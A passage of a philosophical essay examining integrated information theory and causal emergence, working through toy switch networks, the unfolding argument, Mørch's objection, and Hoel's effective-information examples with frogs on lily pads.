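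After two ticks each switch is back where it started, so cutting the connections between them makes no difference. The count has three possible states, each leading to itself, and log₂ 3 is about 1.58. The two switches over one tick have the highest value. If the theory is right, an observer who uses the two-tick table has described the switches correctly but at the wrong grain.

Nobody can carry out this search on a brain, because even at a single grain, a hundred units form more than 10³⁰ candidate sets. Tononi and colleagues reply that a complex can be a maximum without measuring anything. This seems right, since the highest mountain in a range was the highest before anyone surveyed it.

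### A revision that changes the answer

In 2025, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi changed the formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*. They considered a single unit that always copies its own state. An experimenter can discover this by setting the unit to 0 and then to 1. But if nobody interferes, a unit at 1 stays at 1 forever. They argue that, from its own perspective, the unit has no alternatives and so cannot make a difference to itself.

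They therefore added a second quantity, −log₂ p, which is zero when the next state is certain and grows as it becomes less predictable. φ can no longer be higher than this quantity. For our two switches, the revision gives very different results:

| How reliably each switch copies | Probability of the expected next state | φ, 2022 formula | φ, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
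| 90% | 0.81 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 formula moves perfectly reliable switches from the top of the scale to the bottom. Under this formula, they do not exist for themselves at either time step, although cutting the wires between them would disrupt them as much as before.

The revision can also change the grain at which a system is divided into units. Mayner and colleagues discuss two units that each turn on only when both are already on, apart from occasional errors. When errors occur 5% of the time, the two count as one larger unit under the older formula. Under the new one, they count as two small units until the error rate reaches about 9.6%.

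Anyone who applies the same formula to the same switches will get the same φ, so φ is still not a matter of taste. But each formula was meant to measure what the switches are for themselves, and the formulas give conflicting answers about whether there is anything to measure.

The new formula still compares the expected next state with an average over all possible states, set equally often, which is part of what Mayner and colleagues objected to. If two reliable switches are both off, they stay off, and only an experimenter could put them in the other three states. Unreliable switches would reach every state unaided, but the formula weights all states equally even though most systems spend more time in some than in others. Albantakis and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that a system's causal power should not depend on how often somebody has observed each state. Equal weighting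 is a reasonable way to measure what the system could do, but it is less clear why it should capture the system's own perspective.

Another difficulty is where the required unpredictability comes from. Mayner and colleagues mention quantum events, outside disturbances, and uncertainty about the exact state of the parts that make up a larger unit. If the parts behaved deterministically, the larger unit's alternatives would exist only because we left out details about them. They would answer that the system's φ selects the grain, so nobody has decided to ignore the details. Even so, what the unit will do next may already be determined.

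### Only what exists can cause

Kim's exclusion argument suggests that a person causes nothing, because her neurons already cause everything she seems to. Tononi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They hold that only what exists can cause, and that only complexes exist in the full sense. A unit can belong to only one complex, since otherwise the same physical basis would supply its causal power twice. On their view, while a person is conscious, she exists and the neurons in her complex do not exist alongside her, so they cannot compete with her as causes.

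Tononi and colleagues accept that someone who knew the state of every neuron could predict what a person will do, but they deny that this makes the neurons the cause. They compare two identical rows of dominoes that start to fall together. The fall of the third domino in one row predicts the fall of the fourth domino in both rows, but causes it only in its own. This shows that we can predict an event from something that does not cause it, but the example relies on the rows being separate and having a common cause. A person's neurons are connected to her muscles, and stimulating them can move her hand.

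The essay contrasts two ways a hand might go up. In one, a person decides to raise her hand to ask a question. The process starts in her complex, which Tononi and colleagues expect to find towards the back of the cortex, and continues through the motor cortex and spinal cord to the muscles. They call the decision an intrinsic cause because the process starts in something that exists for itself.

In the other, she is in a deep, dreamless sleep when a burst of activity in her spinal cord raises the same hand. The process starts among many tiny complexes, which they call "dust", rather than in a large one. They classify the burst as an extrinsic cause, one that exists as a single thing only for an observer, and they expect it to be weaker on their measure of actual causation. These are still predictions, because their method for tracing a process over many steps is in development.

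Most of the things we ordinarily call causes are extrinsic. Tononi and colleagues describe a rock rolling down a hill and crushing an empty car as "dust causing dust". They think the rock is a cause only relative to a conscious observer, though they don't object to saying that it crushed the car.

The same goes for the human body. It is more integrated than it would be without a few organs, but if φ is highest in part of the cortex, the body is not, properly speaking, what presses a light switch. Potter and Mitchell defend a different kind of agent causation, in which the whole organism is the cause. They wanted to avoid crediting an action to part of the brain, whereas for Tononi and colleagues the physical basis of the agent is part of the brain.

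### Two senses of "exist"

The premise that only what exists can cause is plausible if "exists" has its ordinary sense, but neurons exist in that sense, so the premise does not rule them out as causes. The argument rules them out only if "exists" means "exists for itself", and then we need a reason to believe that only conscious things can be causes. A rock has no perspective, but that does not seem to be a reason to doubt that it could crush a car.

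Cea and Signorelli (2025), in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, make a similar criticism of the theory's view of existence. They grant that being conscious proves that one exists, but this does not mean that only conscious things exist. Owning a passport proves that a person has a nationality, but people without passports have one too. Likewise, a stone does not know that it exists, but that is no reason to deny that it does. Cea and Signorelli suspect that the theory's proponents have confused knowing that one exists with existing.

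They want to keep the mathematics but change what it means, so that whatever has causal power truly exists and the highest φ shows only which systems are conscious. People's bodies would then exist, but so would their neurons, as possible causes of what people do, and the theory would lose its answer to Kim. Anyone who accepts the amendment needs another explanation of how a person can cause her hand to rise when her neurons seem to be enough to raise it.

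Tononi and Boly (2025) keep the stronger view in *Integrated Information Theory*. They ask in what sense a universe without consciousness would exist if it did not exist for anyone, and borrow the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's image of a play performed to empty benches. But a play with no audience still has actors on the stage, so the image shows that nobody would know or care about such a universe, not that it wouldn't exist. On their view, the meteorites that struck the early Moon were not, as whole rocks, causes in the full sense.

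### Measured from outside, absolute from inside

The theory defines physical existence by reference to an observer, which is in tension with its proponents' conclusion that a system can exist absolutely, whether or not anyone observes it. According to Albantakis and colleagues, something exists physically if it can be affected and have effects "as judged by a conscious observer/manipulator". To fill in a transition probability matrix, somebody has to set the units to each state and see what follows.

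Tononi and colleagues reply by distinguishing two meanings of "determined". A researcher can work out the cause-effect structure from the physical units, so it is determined *from* them. But it is not determined *by* them, because the units do not exist first and then produce it. In their view, the structure is what exists, and the units are only what a researcher observes and manipulates to find it.

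Part of this reply is convincing. A person with a fever would have it even if nobody measured her temperature with a thermometer. Similarly, that we discover causal power by intervening does not show that the power depends on our interventions.

A fever is a state of a body that exists whether or not we measure it, but Tononi and colleagues say that the units do not exist as such, and that physical things have no underlying properties such as mass or charge. In their view, an observer can establish only conditional probabilities of the form "if I do this, I see that". We can then ask what makes those probabilities true when nobody is doing or seeing anything. If they hold anyway, the physical world seems to have causal powers independently of observers, and it is hard to see why rocks should not have them too. If they hold only for an observer, a person's existence seems to depend on what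 someone else would see by manipulating her brain.

Tononi and colleagues would presumably choose the first answer, since they assume that a world exists independently of our experience. They could add that this world consists of tiny complexes, each of which exists for itself. Cea and Signorelli doubt that single units can be such complexes, because φ measures what a system loses when we cut it, and a single unit has no parts to separate. Mayner and colleagues deal with this by stipulating that all the intrinsic information of a single unit counts as integrated. This makes the calculation possible but gives no independent reason to think that the unit has a perspective.

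### Mørch's objection

Being a complex is not an intrinsic property by David Lewis's duplicate test, because a set of units can lose that status when somebody wires it into a larger system. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects on this basis that consciousness seems intrinsic but having the highest φ is not, so they cannot be the same thing.

The two switches show how this can happen. Suppose each has a spare socket. The switch copies its partner as usual when the socket is empty or receives an "off" signal, and does the opposite when the socket receives an "on" signal. In one room the sockets are empty, while in another an engineer connects a third switch, C, to both sockets and runs wires from A and B to C. At each tick, C turns on if an odd number of the three switches were on just before, and otherwise turns off.

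While C is off, the pair in one room is an exact duplicate of the pair in the other. Both pairs have a φ of 2 on the 2022 formula, because the theory treats everything outside a candidate system as fixed in its present state. But the three switches together have a φ of 3. Each of their eight states leads to a different next state, so they specify 3 units of information. Cutting all the connections, which ties for the least important cut, loses all 3. On this theory, then, only the pair with empty sockets exists for itself. The 2025 formula does not give zero if every switch is only 80% reliable. The pair by itself then scores 0.64 and the three together score 0.97, so the outcome is the same.

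Cea and Signorelli point out that, according to the theory, we could therefore end a conscious being's existence by changing only things outside it, including things that the theory holds do not truly exist. If the being existed absolutely, its existence should presumably depend less on things outside it.

Whether a system is a complex still does not depend on an observer. Mont Blanc would stop being the highest mountain in the Alps if a higher one rose beside it, whatever anyone thought. Being a complex depends on other systems in the same way. Tononi and colleagues can therefore reject an observer's choice of boundary, but they cannot claim that a complex's existence depends only on what is inside it.

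The claim that φ itself is intrinsic, even if being the maximum is not, holds in the example but not in general. Connecting C leaves the pair's φ at 2. But if A and B copied each other only while C was on, turning C off would reduce the pair's φ to zero. A system's power over itself can therefore depend on its surroundings.

Mørch points out that integrated information theory shares this problem with most theories of consciousness, which have trouble combining three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems do not overlap, and that consciousness is made up of more basic properties. Proponents of the theory could give up the second claim and allow overlapping complexes. The pair would then keep its status when somebody connected C. But a single head would contain an enormous number of conscious beings, and several of them could claim to have raised the same hand. Tononi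 and colleagues also rely on the ban on overlap to say that the person acts and her neurons do not, so if they dropped it, they would lose their grounds for saying so.

### Do the axioms support the postulates?

The ban comes from the exclusion postulate, which is supposed to reflect the fact that every experience is definite. A person's view of her bedroom includes certain things and leaves out others. That does not rule out another experience sharing part of its physical basis. A town and the county that contains it both have definite boundaries. Similarly, the whole cortex and one half of it could each support a definite experience.

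To rule this out, Tononi and colleagues appeal to the principle of maximal existence and to the claim that causal power cannot be supplied twice. A person could not discover either by examining her experience. They compare the claim about causal power to conservation laws in physics. But physicists have tested those laws in many experiments, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would show that two experiences do not share a neuron.

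Other axioms may be too weak to support anything so specific. Tononi and Boly argue that every experience must be "this one", because if we try to imagine it as another one, we have imagined that other experience. The same is true of a teacup or any other object, so we can't use it to determine which objects are conscious or to justify multiplying a probability by a logarithm. The philosopher Tim Bayne has argued that some of the axioms are not self-evident and that the others do not substantially constrain a theory of consciousness.

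The claim that every experience has a structure is less trivial but also less certain. Some meditators describe states of pure awareness without any content. Tononi and colleagues reply that these people have no thoughts and perceive no objects, but still experience something like a vast, luminous expanse, which has a structure. They may be right, but their reply reinterprets what people say about their own experience, so not everybody can verify the claim immediately by introspection.

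Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation" and do not claim it is a deduction. The postulates can therefore be reasonable even if they do not follow logically from the axioms, but certainty about experience does not make the formulas certain. The 2025 revision shows this, because it kept the same axioms but lowered φ for two reliable switches from 2 to 0.

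If the postulates are explanations, we should judge them by how well they explain the evidence. Tononi and colleagues point to the cerebellum, which has many more neurons than the cortex but is organised into largely separate modules. People can lose it without losing consciousness, as we would expect from the theory. The effects of one cortical area on others also break down in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia. These findings support a connection between consciousness and integration, but they do not test the claim that only the maximum exists, because we would expect them even if the cortex contained several overlapping conscious systems.

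## Can two systems that behave alike differ in causal power?

The cerebellum and the sleeping cortex differ from the waking cortex in both what they do and how they are wired, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A better test would compare two systems that do the same thing with different wiring. If agency depends only on what a system would do, either both are agents or neither is, but if causal power depends on internal structure, one could have it and the other lack it.

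### An odd number of signals

Suppose a unit has to track whether it has received an odd number of signals. It starts at 0. At each clock tick it reads an input, flips if the input is 1 and stays the same if the input is 0. To do this it needs a loop, a connection from the unit back to itself.

Three units without a loop can give the same outputs. One stores the latest input and another stores the input before that. The output unit turns on if there is an odd number of 1s among the new input and the two stored ones. Here is what happens if the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1:

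| Tick | Input | Unit with a loop | Output of the loop-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs match for all eight possible sequences of three inputs. By the fourth tick, the loop-free network no longer stores the first input and gives the wrong answer. One more storage unit would fix this, and 1,000 units would be enough for 1,000 inputs, but the unit with a loop can handle any number of inputs.

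Under integrated information theory's 2022 formula, the unit with a loop has a φ of 1, because its present position determines its next one if we hold the input fixed. The loop-free network as a whole has a φ of 0, because signals never travel from its later units to its earlier ones and a cut in that direction therefore makes no difference. The 2025 formula gives 0 to any unit that never makes mistakes. But if the unit with a loop misread one signal in ten, it would score about 0.15, while a loop-free network that made the same mistakes would still score 0.

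Proponents of the theory accept such results. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small networks that produce the same outputs and even go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but form different complexes. They conclude that the networks differ in what they are, even though they are equivalent in what they do.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that pairs like this are a serious problem for any theory that identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure. They call the replacement of loops with extra layers "unfolding". Their argument has four premises:

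1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on what people report.
2. For any network with loops, there is a loop-free network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same inputs and outputs unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We cannot assume in advance that certain internal workings indicate consciousness, because we are trying to find out how the brain gives rise to it.

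The second premise relies on theorems that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, though networks without loops often need many more neurons. In practice, programs of both kinds have played Atari video games better than people.

Suppose a surgeon replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with an implant that has no feedback loops but sends the same signals to the rest of her brain. She still says she hears the rain. If someone who believes that hearing requires feedback loops agrees with her, his theory is false. If he insists that she doesn't hear it, no experiment on what she hears could support him, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that his theory is not scientific.

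The argument also works in the other direction. We can start with a loop-free network, insert a device with loops and a high φ, and then add loop-free units that undo the device's effect on the signal. The outputs stay the same, but φ can be as high as we like. Doerig and colleagues use a similar method to design a system that reports seeing a cat while, according to the theory, it is smelling ham.

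φ still reflects a difference between our two machines that anybody with access to their units can detect. Suppose that after the first signal we set each machine's output to the wrong position by hand. The unit with a loop gets the next two answers wrong, because its output is also its memory, while the loop-free network gets them right, because none of its units reads the output unit. Doerig and colleagues treat stimulation of the brain as another input, so they could add a wire that also carries our interference to the storage units. But setting the output unit alone would still have no later effect. The unfolding argument casts doubt on the further claim that φ marks the difference between existing for oneself and not.

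### The same steps with different parts

The unit with a loop performs the same function as three units, so φ may seem to matter because it measures efficiency. Hanson and Walker (2019) test this idea in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* by constructing pairs of machines with the same number of units and the same pattern of transitions between states.

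Hanson and Walker's simplest example compares two machines, each with two units that can be on or off. The first machine has an AND unit, which turns on if both units were on, and an OR unit, which turns on if at least one was. Three of its four states lead to themselves, and the fourth leads to one of those three. The second machine's states follow the same pattern, but it has an OR unit and a unit that stays as it was, whatever the state of the OR unit. Under the 2014 version of the theory, which Hanson and Walker used, φ is above zero for the first machine and zero for the second.

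The 2022 formula gives the AND/OR pair 0 as well once the pair has settled, because an AND unit that is off stays off and an OR unit that is on stays on, whatever the other unit does. But Hanson and Walker's method also works on the two switches, A and B, that copy each other at every tick and have a φ of 2. We can build a second machine with two units, X and Y, where X is on when A and B would differ and Y is on when A would be on. X never changes, and Y flips at every tick while X is on.

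| A, B | Next A, B | X, Y | Next X, Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | off, off | off, off | off, off |
| off, on | on, off | on, off | on, on |
| on, off | off, on | on, on | on, off |
| on, on | on, on | off, on | off, on |

Each row describes the same step in both machines. But in the second pair, X does not depend on Y, so the pair has a φ of 0. Each of its units still depends on its own previous position and has a φ of 1 by itself, so the 2022 formula gives two single-unit complexes instead of one larger one. The 2025 formula gives 0 in every case.

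Hanson and Walker conclude that φ depends on an arbitrary choice of labels for a machine's states. They think a measure of consciousness should give the same result for any two machines that differ only in those labels. They also think evolution could not favour φ as such if φ makes no difference to the computation. They grant that feedback does have a function in some computations, which would need more units without it.

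"Labels" may be the wrong word, however, because X and Y can be physical switches. If we flip X by hand, both X and Y are different one tick later, whereas flipping A changes only B. Tononi and colleagues also do not let us lower the first machine's φ from 2 to 0 by redescribing it in terms of X and Y, because both would depend on A, and a part may not contribute to more than one larger unit. So φ depends on which parts of the machine are physically separate, and Hanson and Walker are right that this is not a fact about the computation.

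### Evidence from human brains

Defenders of the theory reply that we have evidence besides behaviour. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post about one published defence, reports that the defenders consider it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human when we compare her with a black box. This seems reasonable. People could check early thermometers against what felt hot or cold, and then trust them in places too hot to touch. Similarly, if a measure of brain activity matches what people report, doctors have some reason to trust it in patients who cannot speak.

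Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, holds that we can validate theories of consciousness only in healthy adults who can report their experiences. She writes that integrated information theory predicts that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to an experience, and that changing the connections within the main complex changes the experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

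Tononi and colleagues propose a test that is more directly about action. A person's hand could move because of a tap on a tendon, a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, a sudden urge, or a considered decision about which charity to donate to. They predict that only the urge and the decision will have causes in the main complex, and that the decision will have the stronger cause.

Such experiments could count against the theory, for instance if silent neurons made no difference. But we cannot learn much from them about loop-free machines, because in human brains loops and functions go together. Doerig and colleagues explain that loops save neurons, which helps the brain fit inside the skull. If changing somebody's connections changes what she reports, it has also changed what her brain does. To separate φ from function, we would have to change her φ without changing her reports, and then we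 could not learn from her reports whether her experience had changed.

### How finely should we describe a function?

Another reply is that physical structure is a real difference between systems, and a theory can legitimately be about it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with recurrent processing theory, according to which feedback in the brain can make perception conscious. A loop-free network that mimics the feedback could also be conscious if the algorithm is what matters, but not if the physical causal structure is, because information flows through the network in only one direction and its parts do not constrain one another.

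*When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that supporters of the unfolding argument describe functions too coarsely. The theories they attack allow a non-biological system to be conscious if it has the right abstract network structure, which is close to requiring the right function, described in finer detail. Part of the dispute is therefore about how finely to describe functions. Our two signal counters do the same thing if we compare only their outputs, but not if we compare what each unit does.

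*Time consciousness* argues that the dispute rests on an assumption about time. Unfolding adds layers to a network, but the original and unfolded networks both receive an input at one discrete moment and produce an output at a later one. Two systems can match at those moments but differ in between.

### Does consciousness do anything?

Some of the critics answered these replies in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022). They argue that integrated information theory makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effects. If a system would say the same things whatever its φ, we cannot trust what it says about its experience. The theory's axioms rest on such reports, so accepting the theory would undermine its foundations. The charge of epiphenomenalism is surprising because the theory's proponents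 believe that only conscious beings can truly cause anything.

I think the charge is too strong. When a lamp is plugged into the mains, the mains supply lights it, even though a battery would have worked just as well. Likewise, in the signal counter with a loop, the loop produces the output, even though another machine could produce it without one. The charge is more convincing for the high-φ device whose effects other units undo. According to the theory, that device may be highly conscious, but nothing that happens in it affects the system's output.

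Doerig and colleagues thought that theories based on function, such as global workspace theory, were safe from their argument. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain. They showed that a loop-free network could also make information widely available, by copying it from layer to layer.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) disputes that such theories are safe. It generalises unfolding to a "Substitution Argument", in which we replace a system with any other that gives the same outputs. A theory counts as falsified if it implies a different verdict about the substitute, and as trivial if it depends only on outputs. For example, we could replace our signal counter with a table that lists the answer for each of the eight sequences. A much larger table could, in principle, replace a system that has a global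 workspace and give the same reports without having a workspace itself.

If this argument is right, the dilemma is no special reason to reject φ. It may instead show that the test is too strict, because the test would count against any theory that makes consciousness depend on what happens inside a system.

### A computer that simulates a brain

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses a claim by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch that a conventional computer would not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. They reasoned that each transistor depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so φ would be very low.

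Tononi and colleagues now add that such a computer would not truly cause anything. They describe a system of four logic gates and a computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The four gates form a single complex, but the computer as a whole has a φ of 0. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a φ above 0, but the structures they form would be the same whichever system the computer simulated. Tononi and colleagues conclude that the computer exists as a whole only for its users, and that it causes nothing, since only what exists can cause. They object to the wiring, not to artificial systems as such, and they leave open what follows for quantum computers and computers built to resemble brains.

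Suppose the computer simulates a person's brain and controls a robot body. A defender of Dennett's intentional stance, who treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict it, would still consider the robot as much an agent as the person, whatever its φ. When the room gets dark, the robot presses the light switch, and if the switch is broken, it looks for a torch. The defender's reason would be that "it wants light" predicts the robot's behaviour as well as the person's. An engineer who predicted the robot's movements from its transistors would, like Dennett's Martians, miss that a torch would serve the same purpose as the lamp.

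These views need not conflict over agency, since a system could be an agent in Dennett's sense without existing for itself. They conflict over whether the robot causes the lamp to light, though Tononi and colleagues could call the robot an extrinsic cause, like the rock that crushed the car.

### Who is responsible?

Tononi and colleagues believe that people are responsible for their freely willed actions because the people themselves, not their neurons, cause those actions. On their account, a person acts freely if she is conscious of alternatives, weighs reasons, makes a decision and controls what she does. Her responsibility grows as her choices change her. Someone who decides to study medicine will change the connections in her brain and perhaps her values, so she is partly responsible for the person she becomes. Tononi and colleagues conclude that today's computers are not responsible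 for anything, however intelligently they act, and that this has important legal implications for how we build and operate them.

This conclusion about computers can hold even if they are causes in the ordinary sense. Faulty brakes can cause a crash, but nobody blames the brakes, because responsibility takes more than causing harm. If it takes consciousness, and computers are not conscious, then they are not responsible for the harm they cause.

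A defender of the intentional stance would probably ask instead whether a system responds to reasons, such as whether it keeps promises, heeds warnings and behaves differently after criticism. Tononi and colleagues acknowledge that Dennett's approach supports practices such as holding people responsible, but they think it preserves only a practical kind of free will.

Suppose a woman has her whole brain replaced with a loop-free system and breaks a promise the next day. She makes the same excuses and apology she would have made before the operation. According to Tononi and colleagues' theory, there is no longer a conscious person to blame, but on the intentional stance she is as responsible as she was before. A court could not settle the matter by questioning her, because both sides would predict the same answers.

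## Does greater causal power at a larger scale belong to the system or to the measure?

If Kim's exclusion argument is right, a group of neurons has no causal power beyond that of its members. In 2013 the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi responded by measuring the strength of causal relations in small model systems at several levels of detail. They found that a coarser description sometimes scored higher than the finest one, and called this causal emergence. Their claim goes further than the argument from multiple realisability, which gives reason to think that a coarse state can be a cause, but not that it can be a stronger cause than a finer one.

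### A frog on eight lily pads

Their measure was effective information, or EI, which is how much a system's next state tells us about its present state when we set all present states equally often. For a system with n states,

EI = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ × log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that state i leads to state j, and qⱼ is the average of that probability over all starting states. For each starting state, the formula measures how much the probabilities of the next states differ from these averages. EI is the mean of these differences.

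Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with eight states, which we can picture as a frog on eight lily pads. Seven of the pads are close together. Every minute a frog on one of them jumps, and it is equally likely to land on any of the seven, including the one it just left. The eighth pad is too far away to reach or leave, so a frog on it stays there. To calculate EI, we put the frog on each pad equally often:

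1. A minute later, the frog is on each of the eight pads one-eighth of the time.
2. If we know that it started in the cluster, the probability of each cluster pad rises from 1/8 to 1/7. This start is worth log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits.
3. If we know that it started on the lone pad, the probability that it is there now rises from 1/8 to 1. This start is worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits.
4. The average over the eight starts is (7 × 0.19 + 3) / 8, or 0.54 bits.

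Now suppose we merge the seven pads and record only whether the frog is in the cluster or on the lone pad. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If we set them equally often, knowing the starting state raises the probability of the state that follows from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit for either start. EI therefore rises from 0.54 bits to 1 bit.

Merging the states would raise EI even if the frog did not jump at random. If a frog in the cluster always jumped to the same pad, EI would still be 0.54 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two. EI would be low for the finer description because seven different starts have the same result. For the same reason, merging raises EI from 2.43 bits to 3 in a network Hoel describes, which has six logic gates that never make errors.

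Merging states can also lower EI. The two switches that copy each other at every tick have an EI of 2 bits, because each of their four states leads to a different next state. If we record only how many switches are on, EI falls to 1.58 bits.

### Where the extra half-bit comes from

When we merged the pads, we also changed how often we put the frog on each one. We put it on the lone pad one-eighth of the time in the first calculation and half the time in the second, because the lone pad was then one of only two states.

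We can separate these two changes by keeping all eight pads distinct but starting the frog on the lone pad half the time and on each of the other seven one-fourteenth of the time. A minute later, the probability of finding it on each pad is the same as at the start. Knowing that it started in the cluster raises the probability of each cluster pad from 1/14 to 1/7, and knowing that it started on the lone pad raises the probability of that pad from 1/2 to 1. Each is worth 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit even though we haven't merged any pads.

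We can also merge the seven pads but go on using the lone pad one-eighth of the time:

| What we record | Lone pad one-eighth of the time | Lone pad half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All eight pads | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |
| Cluster or lone pad | 0.54 bits | 1 bit |

The whole gain comes from changing how often we set each state (moving between columns). Merging states (moving from the upper row to the lower) changes nothing here, and in other systems merging by itself can only reduce the figure, because it discards distinctions and never adds any.

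Hoel acknowledges that choosing a coarser model "warps" the distribution of interventions, and he accepts other ways of warping it. In one of his examples, six of eight states lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two stay as they are. Effective information is 0.63 bits when the model includes all eight states, but 1 bit when it leaves out the six random ones.

The EI of the finest description also depends on how we count states. Suppose we record which half of each cluster pad the frog is on, and that it lands on either half at random. There are now 15 states, and putting the frog in each equally often gives an EI of 0.35 bits instead of 0.54, although the frog behaves exactly as before. Hoel shows that in systems of this kind, this EI falls towards zero as the number of states grows, while the EI of the merged description stays at 1 bit.

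### Sending messages by frog

Hoel defends the gain mainly by pointing to a precedent in engineering. In the 1940s, the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that every communication channel has a capacity, the greatest amount of information it can carry reliably per use. To find it, we consider every way of choosing the inputs and take the largest amount of information that any of them gets through.

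Suppose a sender puts the frog on a pad and a receiver looks at the pond a minute later. If the sender treats the eight pads as eight messages, each placement is an attempt to send 3 bits, but the receiver usually cannot tell which cluster pad the frog started on. A sender who uses only two messages, "cluster" and "lone pad", sends 1 bit without error, which is the pond's capacity, so no other method could do better. Hoel concludes that a coarse description works like an error-correcting code, in that it uses more of what he calls the system's causal capacity.

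Channel capacity belongs to the pond. It depends only on the probabilities with which each pad leads to the others. Nobody has to decide how often to set each state, because we take the maximum over all ways of choosing inputs. For the same reason, channel capacity cannot show that the coarse description has more causal power. A sender who distinguishes all eight pads can reach the same 1 bit by using the lone pad half the time. Hoel himself says that causal capacity can approach channel capacity but never exceed it. The coarser scale scores higher only if we set the finer scale's states equally often.

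Hoel considers the objection that an experimenter imposes this distribution on the system. He replies that nature may also set a system's states in statistically regular ways, so some systems may naturally operate at a coarse scale. For example, a current might carry the frog to the lone pad half the time.

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee reply that it is an empirical question whether anything of the kind happens. Shannon's capacity shows which inputs a sender ought to use, but an inexperienced sender may use others. They conclude that Hoel's calculation shows at most that a system has the potential for causal emergence. If a current did favour the lone pad, we could also include that current in the eight-pad description, which would then do as well as the other description.

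The calculation faces a further difficulty as an answer to Kim. If every state of the physical world led to a different next state, as the states of the two switches do, the finest description would always have the highest EI. Hoel thinks it is an open question whether physics is like this. He adds that scientists would still need a way to choose a scale for systems whose smallest parts they cannot observe or control. That is a good reason to use the measure, but Kim's argument was about what causes what, not what scientists can observe.

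### More power or a better explanation?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst thinks Hoel has found something real but described it wrongly. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), he points out that EI measures how reliably an intervention predicts what a system will do next. When we merge states, we treat several outcomes as equivalent, so we can bring about one of the group more reliably than any particular outcome. He doubts that this amounts to a new causal power.

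Like Michael Baumgartner, Dewhurst also points out that nobody can intervene on the larger scale alone. Putting the frog in the cluster means putting it on a particular pad, so any extra causal power would have to show up at the scale of individual pads too. He concludes that only our description of the system has changed.

He still values the measure because he thinks it can identify Dennett's real patterns, such as the frog's staying in the cluster. So he accepts that there are facts about which descriptions work best, and denies only that the best description captures causal power that the others leave out.

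In later work Hoel appeals to multiple realisability. He argues that if a thermostat reads 20°C, the temperature of the room is a better answer to what caused the reading than the exact state of all the air particles, since many other particle states would have produced the same reading. This seems right, but it supports Dewhurst at least as much as Hoel, because a better answer to a question is a better explanation.

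### Merging states that do different things

In the eight-pad pond, all seven cluster pads have the same effects, so merging them seems to lose little. Eberhardt and Lee object that the measure also favours merging states whose effects differ.

A smaller pond with one pad in the middle and one near the edge illustrates their point. A frog on the middle pad is equally likely to be on either pad a minute later. A frog on the edge pad has a 20% chance of hopping onto the bank, where it stays, and otherwise is equally likely to be on either pad. With three states (middle, edge and bank), EI is 0.73 bits. If we merge the two pads into "on the water", EI rises to 0.76 bits, so the merged state is causally emergent by Hoel's original standard.

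But if someone puts the frog on the water, its chance of being on the bank a minute later depends on the pad. The chance is zero from the middle pad and 20% from the edge pad. Hoel defines an intervention on a merged state as an equal mixture of interventions on its members, which gives 10%, the wrong figure for both pads.

Philosophers call such interventions ambiguous. Eberhardt and Lee compare them to interventions on total cholesterol, which has components with different effects on the heart. The effect of raising the total depends on which component we raise, and researchers came to treat the components separately. Assuming an equal mixture lets us calculate an effect, but Eberhardt and Lee see no reason why nature or a doctor should mix the components equally.

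They also found that the best description can depend on the order in which we simplify. Suppose a third pond has two neighbouring pads and a distant one. Each minute, a frog on one of the neighbours has an 80% chance of staying put and otherwise jumps to the other neighbour. A frog on the distant pad never moves. If we look every minute, EI is 1.10 bits for three states and 1 bit if we merge the neighbours, so we should keep them separate. If we look every two minutes, the chance of finding the frog on the same neighbouring pad falls to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). EI is then 0.98 bits for three states and still 1 bit for two, so we should merge the neighbours.

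We keep three states if we choose the best description before working out what happens over two minutes, but only two if we choose it afterwards. Eberhardt and Lee think a description of how a system works at a larger scale should not depend on this order. Defenders of emergence could reply that different time scales may call for different descriptions, as hourly and seasonal forecasts may. Even so, the result makes it harder to regard the emergent scale as a fixed feature of the pond.

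A similar dependence appears in larger simulations. Chen (2025), in *A Law of Emergence*, divided a simulated magnet into square blocks and measured EI per block over one time step. EI rose from 0.03 bits for single sites to 1.46 for blocks 16 sites wide, then fell to 1.08 for blocks 32 sites wide. Larger blocks average out noise, but an intervention's influence does not have time to spread across them. The peak is a repeatable result about the simulated magnet, though Chen expects it to move if the time step changes and calls the measure "experimenter-centric". In a second simulation, of 400 agents that leave trails for one another, the peak was much less clear, at 0.86 bits against 0.76 for the next best size, each with a standard error of 0.05.

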